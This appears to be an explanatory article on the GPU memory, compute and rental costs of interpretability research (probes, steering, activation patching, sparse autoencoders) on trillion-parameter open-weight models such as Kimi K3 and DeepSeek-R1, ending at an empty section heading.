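# Compute and memory limits on outside interpretability research with the largest open-weight models

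## What looking inside an open-weight model involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone with the hardware can download and run. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest open-weight language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Interpretability research studies what a model computes between its input and its output. Researchers record the intermediate numbers while a model processes a text, sometimes change them, and check how the output changes. They might want to know whether a model that makes a false statement has some internal sign that the statement is false, or which intermediate steps led it to an answer.

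Internal analysis is research that reads or changes a model's internal numbers rather than studying only its inputs and outputs, so it requires the model's weights. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, The Indian Express noted in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, which prevents researchers from looking inside their models.

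### How a transformer processes a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a vector length of 7,168.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 93 of them in Kimi K3. A layer has two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "she" can take up information about the person named two sentences before. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. In the standard design neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on:

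x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

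Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text, such as the residual stream after each layer and the output of each attention and feed-forward part. Unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next. For a single token, Kimi K3's residual stream has 7,168 numbers after each of its 93 layers, or about 667,000 in total.

Some of the newest models modify the plain sum described above. Moonshot AI lists "Attention Residuals" among the components of Kimi K3. In this design, a layer draws on the outputs of earlier layers in learned proportions. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, includes "Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections" in its specification for DeepSeek V4. These carry several residual streams in parallel and mix them between layers. The basic idea of reading a vector between layers still applies to both designs, but an analysis tool that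 assumes one stream and simple addition may need rewriting.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

In a dense model every token passes through all the layers' parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is the best-known large example. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the feed-forward part of most layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's update is then a weighted sum of the outputs of the selected experts:

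feed-forward(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ the weight that the router assigns to it.

An MoE model's total parameter count includes every expert, while its active parameter count includes only the parameters used to process any one token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each MoE layer and selects 16 of them per token, in addition to two shared experts. Of its 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion, or 3.7%, are active. That is about twice the proportion of experts selected (16 in 896, or 1.8%) because the attention parameters and shared experts are used for every token.

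The active parameter count largely determines how much arithmetic the model does per token. The total parameter count determines how much memory it occupies, because the router may send the next token to any expert and the software has to keep all of them accessible. Sparse routing also reduces how much data a given text provides about any one part of the network. If Kimi K3's router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process one token in 56, and a researcher studying a particular expert would have to run correspondingly more text to observe it.

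### The main kinds of internal analysis

In the lightest analyses, the researcher only reads the model's activations. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. To train one, the researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the residual stream at one layer, and fits a function that is usually no more complicated than p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the saved vector, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, information about the property is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

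Steering changes activations during a run. The researcher adds a direction v, called a steering vector, to the residual stream, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on one set of prompts, such as polite ones, and subtract the average on a contrasting set. If adding the vector shifts the model's behaviour in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on that behaviour, although a large α can simply damage the output.

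Researchers use activation patching to answer a narrower causal question. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". They then repeat the second run but replace one activation with its counterpart from the first. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the answer depends on information in that activation. Each test covers one location (a layer, a token position, a component) and needs its own run, so a full map of a large model takes very many runs.

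Gradient attribution is a cheaper approximation. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change with a small change in each activation, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all activations together. Multiplying the gradient at a location by the difference between the two runs there gives an estimate of what patching would have done:

estimated effect ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · ∂m/∂a

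Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations from the first and second prompts, the gradient comes from the second run, and m is the output measure, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The estimate is good where m changes roughly linearly with the activations, and can be poor elsewhere.

Individual entries of an activation vector tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to separate the mixture. In its basic form it computes a long list of features f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs the activation from them as x̂ = Vf + c. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features,

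‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

and the penalty leaves only a few features active on any token. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a feature fires and try to describe it in words. A transcoder has the same sparse structure but a different target: it takes the input of a feed-forward part and predicts that part's output. An SAE thus breaks up a state of the model, and a transcoder approximates one of its computations.

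In circuit tracing, the researcher replaces the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the final prediction. The result is a graph of the steps that led to one output on one prompt. The graph describes the substitute network, so how well it explains the original model depends on how closely the transcoders reproduce the layers they replace.

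### Why a text API is not enough

Most people use large models through a commercial API, a service that accepts text over the internet and returns text. In the sample code on Kimi K3's model card, which is typical, the user sends a list of messages and a few settings, such as a maximum length, and gets back an answer and the reasoning text that preceded it. Some services also return the probabilities of a few likely next tokens.

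A service that only returns generated text gives researchers no access to the model's layers. Probes and SAEs need activations, which the service computes and then discards. Steering and patching need a way to change values in the middle of a run. Gradient attribution needs a backward pass, which generating text does not require. The model's reasoning text is also output, generated token by token, and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

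The restriction applies to an open-weight model as much as to a secret one if the researcher reaches it through an API. For example, Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. According to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), customers can either rent Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service or download the weights and run them with the open-source programs SGLang and vLLM. Internal analysis requires control over a running copy, which an ordinary rental of text output does not provide.

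### The largest open-weight models in late 2026

The table lists leading open-weight models as of early December 2026, with three older ones for comparison. Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight, and MXFP4 uses four plus a small scale factor shared by a block of parameters. Lower precision makes the file much smaller. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the download as 2.22 terabytes in BF16 and 626 gigabytes in MXFP4.

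| Model | Developer | Release of weights | Total parameters | Active per token | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405B | 405B (dense) | BF16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671B | 37B | FP8 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | FP8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | FP4 experts, mixed FP8 elsewhere |
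| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | MXFP4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | 753B | about 40B | FP8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October 2026 | 816B | 42B | — |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | late October 2026 | 1T | — | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | early November 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | MXFP4 experts |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1T | 55B | MXFP4, MXFP8 and BF16 |

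The sizes for V4-Pro come from DeepSeek's model card, which also lists a smaller model, V4-Flash, with 285 billion parameters and 13 billion active. Nvidia (2026), which published a compressed copy of DeepSeek's August revision of V4-Pro, counts 1.65 trillion parameters in that version. The total for GLM-5.3 is exact, because Z.ai's official repository, *GLM 5.3* (2026), lists the number of stored parameters. The active count of 40 billion is less certain, because SemiAnalysis traces it to the developer's statement about GLM-5, an earlier model with the same architecture. The figures for Muse Spark Open come from CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, and the size of Mistral's model comes from Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

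Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with some changes to its attention layers. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November, and IT之家's *Day-0 支持：摩尔线程完成 3 万亿级参数 Kimi-K3.1 Pro 适配，支持文本与图片推理*, a Chinese report on running the model on domestic chips, mentions its four-bit expert weights. At its release, the model ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' sessions. Amazon says Ergo leads open-weight models on Amazon's own unpublished tests, so which open-weight model is now the most capable depends on whose measurements one trusts.

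Low precision has become part of how developers make these models. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with simulated rounding from supervised fine-tuning onward, which prepared the model for four-bit weights instead of leaving compression to the end. Z.ai's repository stores 751 billion of GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters in FP8. The exceptions include the routers, the token lookup table and the output matrix.

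Total size has grown much faster than computation per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses roughly a quarter as many per token. Much of the growth is recent. Kimi K2 had one trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, as Wency Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. Just before Kimi K3 appeared, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Laurie Chen (2026) in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*.

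Licences are at most a small obstacle to outside research on these models. DeepSeek distributes V4 under the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to language models and take in more than $20 million a year, and Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies above the same revenue. Neither restriction would ordinarily apply to a university laboratory running its own experiments. ABC Money reports that the US government is considering restrictions on American enterprises' use of Chinese open-weight models, which could later affect researchers.

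Generating text from a large model is not always hard. CNA reports that Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to run, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* notes that being able to download it is far from being able to run it locally. Studying a model's internals requires more than running it. Researchers need access to its activations, and some methods also require them to compute gradients or train further networks.

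## How much memory the largest models need

A GPU, the kind of processor that runs nearly all large models, computes quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so anyone who wants to study a large model's internals needs enough GPU memory to hold it. Data-centre GPUs usually come eight to a server, called a node. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a node of eight has 640 GB. CloudPrice's *p5en.48xlarge vs p6-b200.48xlarge* lists the later H200 at 141 GB, or 1,128 GB for eight. Eight B200s, from the next generation, have 1,440 GB according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

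A running model needs memory for four things:

memory ≈ weights + key-value cache + working activations + overhead

### Weights

The weights take up most of the space in a large model, and their size is easy to calculate:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. The sizes in this table are calculated from the formula.

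| Parameters | Example | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| 671B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| 1T | Kimi K2 | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8T | Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A 70B model at 16 bits fits on two H100s with 20 GB to spare. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) put the limit for well-equipped laboratories at about this size. They describe using larger models as "a leap in technical complexity and resource requirements" and give the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which takes about 1 TB at 16 bits.

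Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of memory at 16 bits, 170 GB more than eight H100s have. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the BF16 model does not fit on one eight-H100 machine and that Meta ran it on 16 GPUs in two machines. One machine with eight H200s would now hold it.

DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to fitting on the 640 GB node. At its published precision of 8 bits, its weights take 671 GB, which is 31 GB too large. Even if rounding in the nominal sizes closed that gap, no memory would be left for processing text. Eight H200s can hold the weights with 457 GB to spare.

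The formula somewhat underestimates the size of low-precision files. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters should take 550 GB at 4 bits, but Amazon's 4-bit download is 626 GB, 14% more, because the scale factors take space and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. If Kimi K3's weights also exceeded the estimate by 14%, they would take about 1,600 GB instead of 1,400 GB and would no longer fit on eight B200s.

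### The key-value cache

In the attention part of a layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the key to decide how much attention they should give the token, and the value is the information the token passes on. Because neither vector changes as the text grows, software that generates text stores them in a key-value cache instead of processing the whole text again for each new token. *DeServe* (2025), a paper on cheaper ways to run language models, notes that serving systems often load the cache into GPU memory alongside the weights when they start.

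The size of the cache is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 covers keys and values. Heads are parallel attention units within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each one's vectors. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 128 attention heads, but groups of 16 heads share one set of keys and values, so only eight sets need storing. Its head dimension is 128, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) confirms. With two bytes per number, the arithmetic for one token is:

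2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.52 MB

A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs half a gigabyte of memory. A prompt at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens needs 68 GB, which nearly fills an H100. A batch of 32 prompts with 8,192 tokens each needs 135 GB. Without shared keys and values, each figure would be 16 times larger, and a full-length prompt would need more than a terabyte.

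Newer models reduce the cache further. Inkling, a one-trillion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 66 layers, but only 11 of them attend to the whole text. The other 55 attend only to a limited window of preceding text, according to the developers of the vLLM software. These layers therefore add almost nothing to the cache as a long text grows.

Some internal analyses do not need a cache. A researcher who only wants the residual stream for a fixed set of texts can run each text through the model in one pass and discard each layer's keys and values once that layer has finished. The cache matters when the model generates text, for example when a researcher steers it and reads the answer, or probes a long chain of reasoning as the model writes it.

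### Working activations and overhead

Working activations are the temporary numbers that a layer uses while it computes. In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream has 16,384 numbers per token, which take up 33 KB at 16 bits each. A wider vector inside the feed-forward part has 53,248 numbers per token and takes up 106 KB. Software normally reuses the same memory for the next layer, so extra layers add little memory. A batch of 32,768 tokens needs about 1.1 GB for the residual stream and 3.5 GB for each copy of the wider vector.

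The output scores can take more memory than either. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so a full set of 32-bit scores takes 512 KB per token, about as much as the token's share of the key-value cache. The scores for the same batch take 17 GB. A program that only generates text can skip most of them because it needs scores for just the last token of each prompt, but research code that compares predictions at every position needs them all. Analyses that keep activations from many layers, or run a backward pass, need still more memory.

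The rest goes to overhead from GPU drivers and libraries, buffers for communication between GPUs, and gaps that the software cannot fill. The amount depends on the program and its settings. An illustrative allowance of 10% leaves 576 GB usable on eight H100s, 1,015 GB on eight H200s and 1,296 GB on eight B200s.

Several models that fit in a node's nominal memory fit only tightly, or not at all, in its usable memory. A one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits loads on the H200 node but leaves only 15 GB for cache and activations. At 4 bits, the same model leaves 76 GB on the H100 node, which is enough to work with short texts. DeepSeek-R1 converted to 16 bits fits in the B200 node's nominal memory but not in its usable memory.

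### Why a mixture of experts saves computation but not memory

A common estimate of a model's computation is two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. By that estimate, Kimi K3 does about 0.21 trillion operations per token and Llama 3.1 405B about 0.81 trillion, yet Kimi K3 needs more memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the 104 billion parameters that process one token would take only 52 GB, less than one H100 has, but the whole model takes at least 1,400 GB.

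The software cannot load just those 52 GB in advance, because each layer's router chooses experts based on the previous layer's output. Software can fetch experts from slower memory as the routers select them, but the GPU is then idle much of the time.

Nor does it help to process many tokens together, since different tokens select different experts. Suppose a layer has E experts, selects k of them per token and spreads tokens evenly and independently. After N tokens, the share of experts that at least one token has used is:

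share used = 1 − (1 − k/E)ᴺ

Kimi K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token (k = 16, E = 896), so 56 tokens would use 64% of the experts, and 256 tokens, about a long paragraph, would use 99%. Inkling selects six of 256 and would reach 99% after 195 tokens. Real routers spread tokens less evenly than this calculation assumes, and a batch of similar texts may leave more experts unused. But researchers who train a probe or a sparse autoencoder run thousands of varied texts through the model, which will eventually use almost every expert.

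Storing a model's routed experts at 4 bits considerably reduces the memory it needs. The vLLM developers ran Inkling on four GB200 GPUs, using a version that stores the routed experts at 4 bits and everything else at 16. Four of these GPUs have about 720 GB of memory, assuming 180 GB each, as AWS's figure for the B200 implies. Thinking Machines Lab also published a 16-bit version, which would need about 2,000 GB for its weights alone.

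### Splitting a model across GPUs

Once a model is too large for one GPU, the software has to divide it, and there are three main ways of doing so.

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across the GPUs. Every GPU works on every token using its slice of each matrix, and the GPUs then add up their partial results. If eight GPUs share Llama 3.1 405B, each handles 6,656 of the 53,248 numbers in the wide feed-forward vector. The GPUs usually exchange results twice per layer, or 252 times for one pass through the model's 126 layers, so they need very fast links.

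Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The first group of GPUs might hold layers 1 to 63 and the second group layers 64 to 126. Only the residual stream has to travel between them, once per pass, but the second group is idle until the first has finished. Meta's engineers reduced the idle time by splitting each batch into two micro-batches, so that both groups could work at once. Total throughput rose, although each request took longer.

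In a mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism puts whole experts on different GPUs. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each layer, so with 16 GPUs, each would hold 56 experts per layer. The software sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its selected experts and then collects the results. If many tokens go to the same expert, the GPU that holds it falls behind and the others wait.

Engineers often combine these methods, and vLLM supports all three for Inkling. A fourth method, data parallelism, runs complete copies of the model on different texts. This speeds up a large job, but each copy needs enough memory for the whole model.

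### Crossing from one node to several

Going from one GPU to eight in the same server mostly requires changing settings, but adding a second server is harder, mainly because the connection between servers is much slower than the links inside them. AWS lists 1,800 gigabytes per second between GPUs in its eight-B200 servers, while the network connection provides 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second for each GPU. The links inside the server are therefore 36 times faster, or 18 times if the 1,800 figure adds both directions together, as Nvidia's figures usually do.

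Data moves much faster within a machine than between machines, so Meta's engineers ran Llama 3.1 405B on two machines with tensor parallelism inside each and pipeline parallelism between them. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the residual stream crosses the network once, and its 134 MB take about 2.7 milliseconds to send over a single 400-gigabit link. Tensor parallelism across both machines would need 252 exchanges per pass. If each carried the same amount over the same link, communication would take two-thirds of a second.

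Computing gradients also uses the pipeline less efficiently than generating text, where the next batch can enter before the last one has left. A backward pass has to travel through the stages in reverse order, so GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to useful time as (P − 1) ÷ (V × M), where P is the number of pipeline groups, V the number of separate blocks of layers on each, and M the number of micro-batches. With two groups, one block on each and a single prompt, the idle time equals the useful time. Researchers with enough memory can lower this ratio by running many prompts together.

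Scheduling also becomes harder, because both nodes must be free at the same time and have a fast connection to each other. A shared cluster may have spare nodes for hours without having such a pair. Cloud companies sell services that help with this. For example, AWS places the servers in an advance reservation close together in the data centre, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*.

Hardware failures are a smaller problem for research on 16 GPUs than for large training runs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, and faulty GPUs and GPU memory were the two most common causes. At the same rate per GPU, a 16-GPU setup would have an interruption about once every four months. This is only a rough estimate, because training strains hardware differently from research. Researchers' own errors are probably more frequent, and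 they waste more GPU time on two nodes than on one. If one GPU runs out of memory or stops responding, the other 15 stop too, and the software may have to reload hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues add that even researchers who have the machines must do extra work to fit their experiment code to the model's precision and the way it is divided across GPUs. Code for a small model can read an activation directly, but when a model runs on 16 GPUs, the same activation may be split across several of them.

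Newer hardware can hold larger models. Eight B300 GPUs, the successors to the B200, have more than 2,000 GB of memory in total, enough for Kimi K3 at its published precision on one server. Nvidia also sells racks in which as many as 72 GPUs share the fast links normally found inside a node. AWS rents these systems in units of 36 or 72 GPUs.

### What the hardware costs to rent

Most outside groups that need such a machine for a limited time would rent it. List prices for the same hardware vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices taken from the providers' own pages on 10 October. At eight times the per-GPU rate, eight H100s cost $31.92 an hour at Lambda and $36.00 at Nebius, both specialist GPU clouds. AWS charged $55.04 an hour on demand, Google $88.49 and Microsoft $98.32.

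AWS also sells Capacity Blocks, which are fixed-period reservations paid for in advance. The table uses their rates because AWS publishes them for all the relevant GPUs. The H100 price is the October rate from IntuitionLabs. The others come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* and applied before a revision due in October 2026, so current prices may be higher. The weekly and yearly costs are calculated from the hourly rate for continuous use.

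| Setup | GPU memory | Largest models it holds | Hour | Week | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | 640 GB | 405B at 8 bits; 1T at 4 bits | $47.76 | $8,000 | $418,000 |
| 8 × H200 | 1,128 GB | 405B at 16 bits; 671B at 8 bits | $47.76–54.92 | $8,000–9,200 | $418,000–481,000 |
| 8 × B200 | 1,440 GB | 1T at 8 bits | $98.84 | $16,600 | $866,000 |
| 2 nodes of 8 × H200 | 2,256 GB | 2.8T at 4 bits | $95.52–109.84 | $16,000–18,500 | $837,000–962,000 |
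| 8 × B300 | over 2,000 GB | 2.8T at 4 bits | $112.32 | $18,900 | $984,000 |

The smallest workable setup for DeepSeek-R1 at its published precision is thus one H200 node, at about $50 an hour. Running Kimi K3 costs roughly twice as much. The single B300 server costs only 2% to 18% more than the two H200 nodes, and it spares a researcher from having to make an experiment work across a network.

A group that commits to a full year pays much less per hour. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract was $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At the March price, eight GPUs cost about $165,000 for a year, or 39% of the yearly figure in the table. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, providers typically ask for a quarter of the total in advance, which here would be about $41,000.

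Public one-year prices for the H200 are harder to find. On AWS's list before the October revision, an H200 node cost 15% to 32% more than an H100 node in the same US regions. Adding that premium to the March contract price gives an estimate of $190,000 to $218,000 a year, which is probably too low by now. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H200 rents had risen 160% since January and H100 rents 35%, citing data from the price-tracking firm Ornn published by the investor Andreessen Horowitz.

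### Short rentals and standing access

A short rental suits an experiment that is ready to run. A group can develop its code on a small model, then reserve a node for two days to collect activations from DeepSeek-R1 on a prepared set of texts. At $54.92 an hour, two days cost about $2,600. AWS describes its Capacity Blocks as meant for short workloads on a future date. Customers can reserve them up to eight weeks ahead, for between one day and several weeks, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*.

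Exploratory interpretability research seldom follows a fixed plan. A researcher looks at one result, guesses what a direction or an expert does, tries an intervention and revises the guess. Many of the runs take seconds, and each depends on the result of the last. This work needs a copy of the model that stays loaded, so the group pays for the GPUs even when nobody is using them. If a group uses the model for 40 hours a week, a permanently reserved node is idle 76% of the time.

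A group can save money by renting by the hour, only during working time. At AWS's on-demand price, using eight H100s for 40 hours a week costs about $2,200 a week, or $114,000 a year, compared with $165,000 for the one-year contract. The contract becomes cheaper at about 57 hours a week, or at about 99 if the alternative is Lambda's lower hourly rate. But a group that rents by the hour has to find a free machine and load the model again at the start of every session.

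In 2026 that second condition was often the harder to meet. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that some large providers had stopped renting out single nodes. Half the providers it asked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s had none. The shortage continued into November, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers had already taken most of AWS's large committed capacity through 2027. AWS still reserves some capacity for on-demand use, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), but users who discussed Jassy's remarks reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand.

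## What each kind of internal analysis adds to the cost

A group whose machine can hold a model can run a forward pass, which processes text through all the layers to produce predictions. Some internal analyses add only a few kilobytes of storage to that pass, while others need thousands of extra runs, petabytes of disk space or a second set of networks to train.

The examples below use a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The calculations assume a residual stream of 7,168 numbers and 61 layers, 58 of which are MoE layers with 256 routed experts each. Eight of the routed experts in each MoE layer process any given token. A forward pass takes about 74 billion operations per token, at two operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters.

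The table runs roughly from cheap to expensive. All its figures are calculated for this example model.

| Analysis | Runs of the model | Extra storage or memory | Extra network to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One pass over labelled texts | 14 KB per saved vector | About 7,000 parameters |
| Steering | One pass over contrasting prompts, then ordinary generation | 14 KB per steered layer | None |
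| Gradient attribution | Equivalent of three or four passes per pair of prompts | At least 0.9 MB per token | None |
| Activation patching | 6,100 runs per pair of 100-token prompts | 87 MB per pair | None |
| Labelling experts | One pass over a large text sample | About 1.4 KB per token | None |
| SAE for one layer | One pass over billions of tokens | 14 TB per billion tokens | 0.9 to 15 billion parameters |
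| SAEs for all layers | One pass over billions of tokens | 870 TB per billion tokens | 57 to 917 billion parameters |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One pass over billions of tokens | 1,750 TB per billion tokens | 229 billion parameters or more |

### Probes and steering vectors

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and often keeps just one vector per text, such as the one for the last token. At 16 bits per number, each vector takes 14,336 bytes. The vectors for ten thousand texts take 143 MB for one layer and 8.7 GB for all 61, so the researcher can save the vectors from every layer and decide later which layer works best. The probe has 7,169 parameters and trains in moments on a laptop.

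The run is short too. Ten thousand texts of 200 tokens each come to two million tokens. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-GPU node while saving activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter reasoning model. At that speed, two million tokens would take less than two and a half minutes, and loading the weights could easily take longer.

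A steering vector for one layer also takes 14 KB. Adding it to the residual stream requires 7,168 additions per token, which is negligible next to the model's 74 billion operations per token. Applying a probe during generation takes about as little compute. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed two Goodfire employees, describes the company's probes as adding "near-zero latency", and the arithmetic supports that claim.

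Steering takes more compute when researchers have to search for a setting that works. Testing ten layers at ten strengths on 100 prompts, with 500-token answers, requires generating five million tokens. A model generates text much more slowly than it processes a prompt, because it can't start a new token until it has finished the one before.

### Activation patching

Patching tests one location at a time. With 61 layers, a 100-token prompt has 61 × 100 = 6,100 locations in the residual stream, one per layer and token position. A complete map therefore takes 6,100 runs, which process 610,000 tokens in total, plus the run that supplies the replacement activations.

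How long this takes depends mostly on the software. If it can process many copies of the prompt together, changing a different location in each, a node running at Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second would finish in about 44 seconds. If it tests one location at a time and each run takes a second, the map takes an hour and 42 minutes. At that speed, repeating it for 100 pairs of prompts, enough to check that a result is not peculiar to one sentence, would take a week and cost roughly $8,500, at about $50 an hour for an H200 node.

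Patching individual experts requires more runs. The model has 58 × 256 = 14,848 routed experts, so one run for each takes just over four hours at a second per run. Each run patches all of an expert's outputs across the prompt together. A finer map would test each expert separately at each token it processes. With eight experts per token in each of 58 layers, a 100-token prompt has 46,400 such combinations, which would take about 13 hours.

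Mixtures of experts also complicate the experiment itself. An expert that processed a token in the first run may not have processed the corresponding token in the second, so there is no output to replace. The researcher then has to choose an alternative, such as adding the expert's output from the first run. A patch in an early layer can also change which experts later routers select, so the measured effect may come partly from the change in experts.

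Changing an activation at one layer and position cannot affect earlier layers or earlier tokens, so software that saves those results only has to recompute the rest. Averaged over all locations, this takes about a quarter of the computation of a full run. Researchers can also reduce the work by patching blocks of layers and tokens first, then looking more closely at the blocks that change the answer. This may miss two locations in the same block if their effects cancel out.

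### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all 6,100 patches using a forward pass on each of the two prompts and a backward pass on one prompt. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations, but not for weights, takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the whole estimate takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

Gradient-based analysis needs more memory than patching, however, because computing gradients requires many of the intermediate values from the forward pass, which text generation normally discards. If the software saved the equivalent of 20 residual-stream vectors per layer, an illustrative figure, each token would take 17.5 MB. A batch of 32 prompts with 1,000 tokens each would take 560 GB, nearly as much as the model's weights at 8 bits. The software can instead save only the residual stream between layers and recompute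 the other values when it needs them. The same batch then takes 28 GB, plus temporary space for one layer, but recomputing the values adds another forward pass.

Software is often the harder problem. Inference engines, the programs that generate text efficiently, combine many operations into single steps and usually have no code for computing gradients through them. Training software can compute gradients but may not support the compressed format the developer published the weights in. Converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 to 16 bits avoids this problem but makes the model too large for one H200 node.

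Gradient estimates can also be wrong in an MoE model when a patch makes the router switch to a different expert, because gradients only show how the output changes when a selected expert receives slightly more or less weight. A common precaution is to rank locations by gradient and patch the highest-ranking ones directly, which takes perhaps 50 runs instead of 6,100.

### Saving activations for a dictionary

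An SAE or transcoder learns a list of features, which researchers call a dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that SAEs, unlike probes and steering vectors, "can be highly expensive and difficult to train". The first reason is the amount of training data, because a dictionary needs activations from billions of tokens.

The storage for the example model is simple to calculate:

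7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 14,336 bytes per token per layer

Storing activations for a billion tokens takes about 14 TB for one layer and 874 TB for all 61. Kimi K3, which has the same width but 93 layers, would need 1,333 TB. Training a transcoder requires both the input and the output of a feed-forward block, which doubles the storage.

Saving activations from every layer also requires fast disks. A single node processing 14,000 tokens per second produces 0.2 GB of activations per second for one layer and 12 GB per second for all 61.

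A group can avoid storing activations by training the dictionary on them as the model produces them, but it must then run the large model again each time it tries a new setting, such as a wider dictionary or a different sparsity penalty. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They add that generating them during training makes more sense when disk space is limited, disks are slow, or the researchers already know the exact settings they want.

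### Training the dictionary

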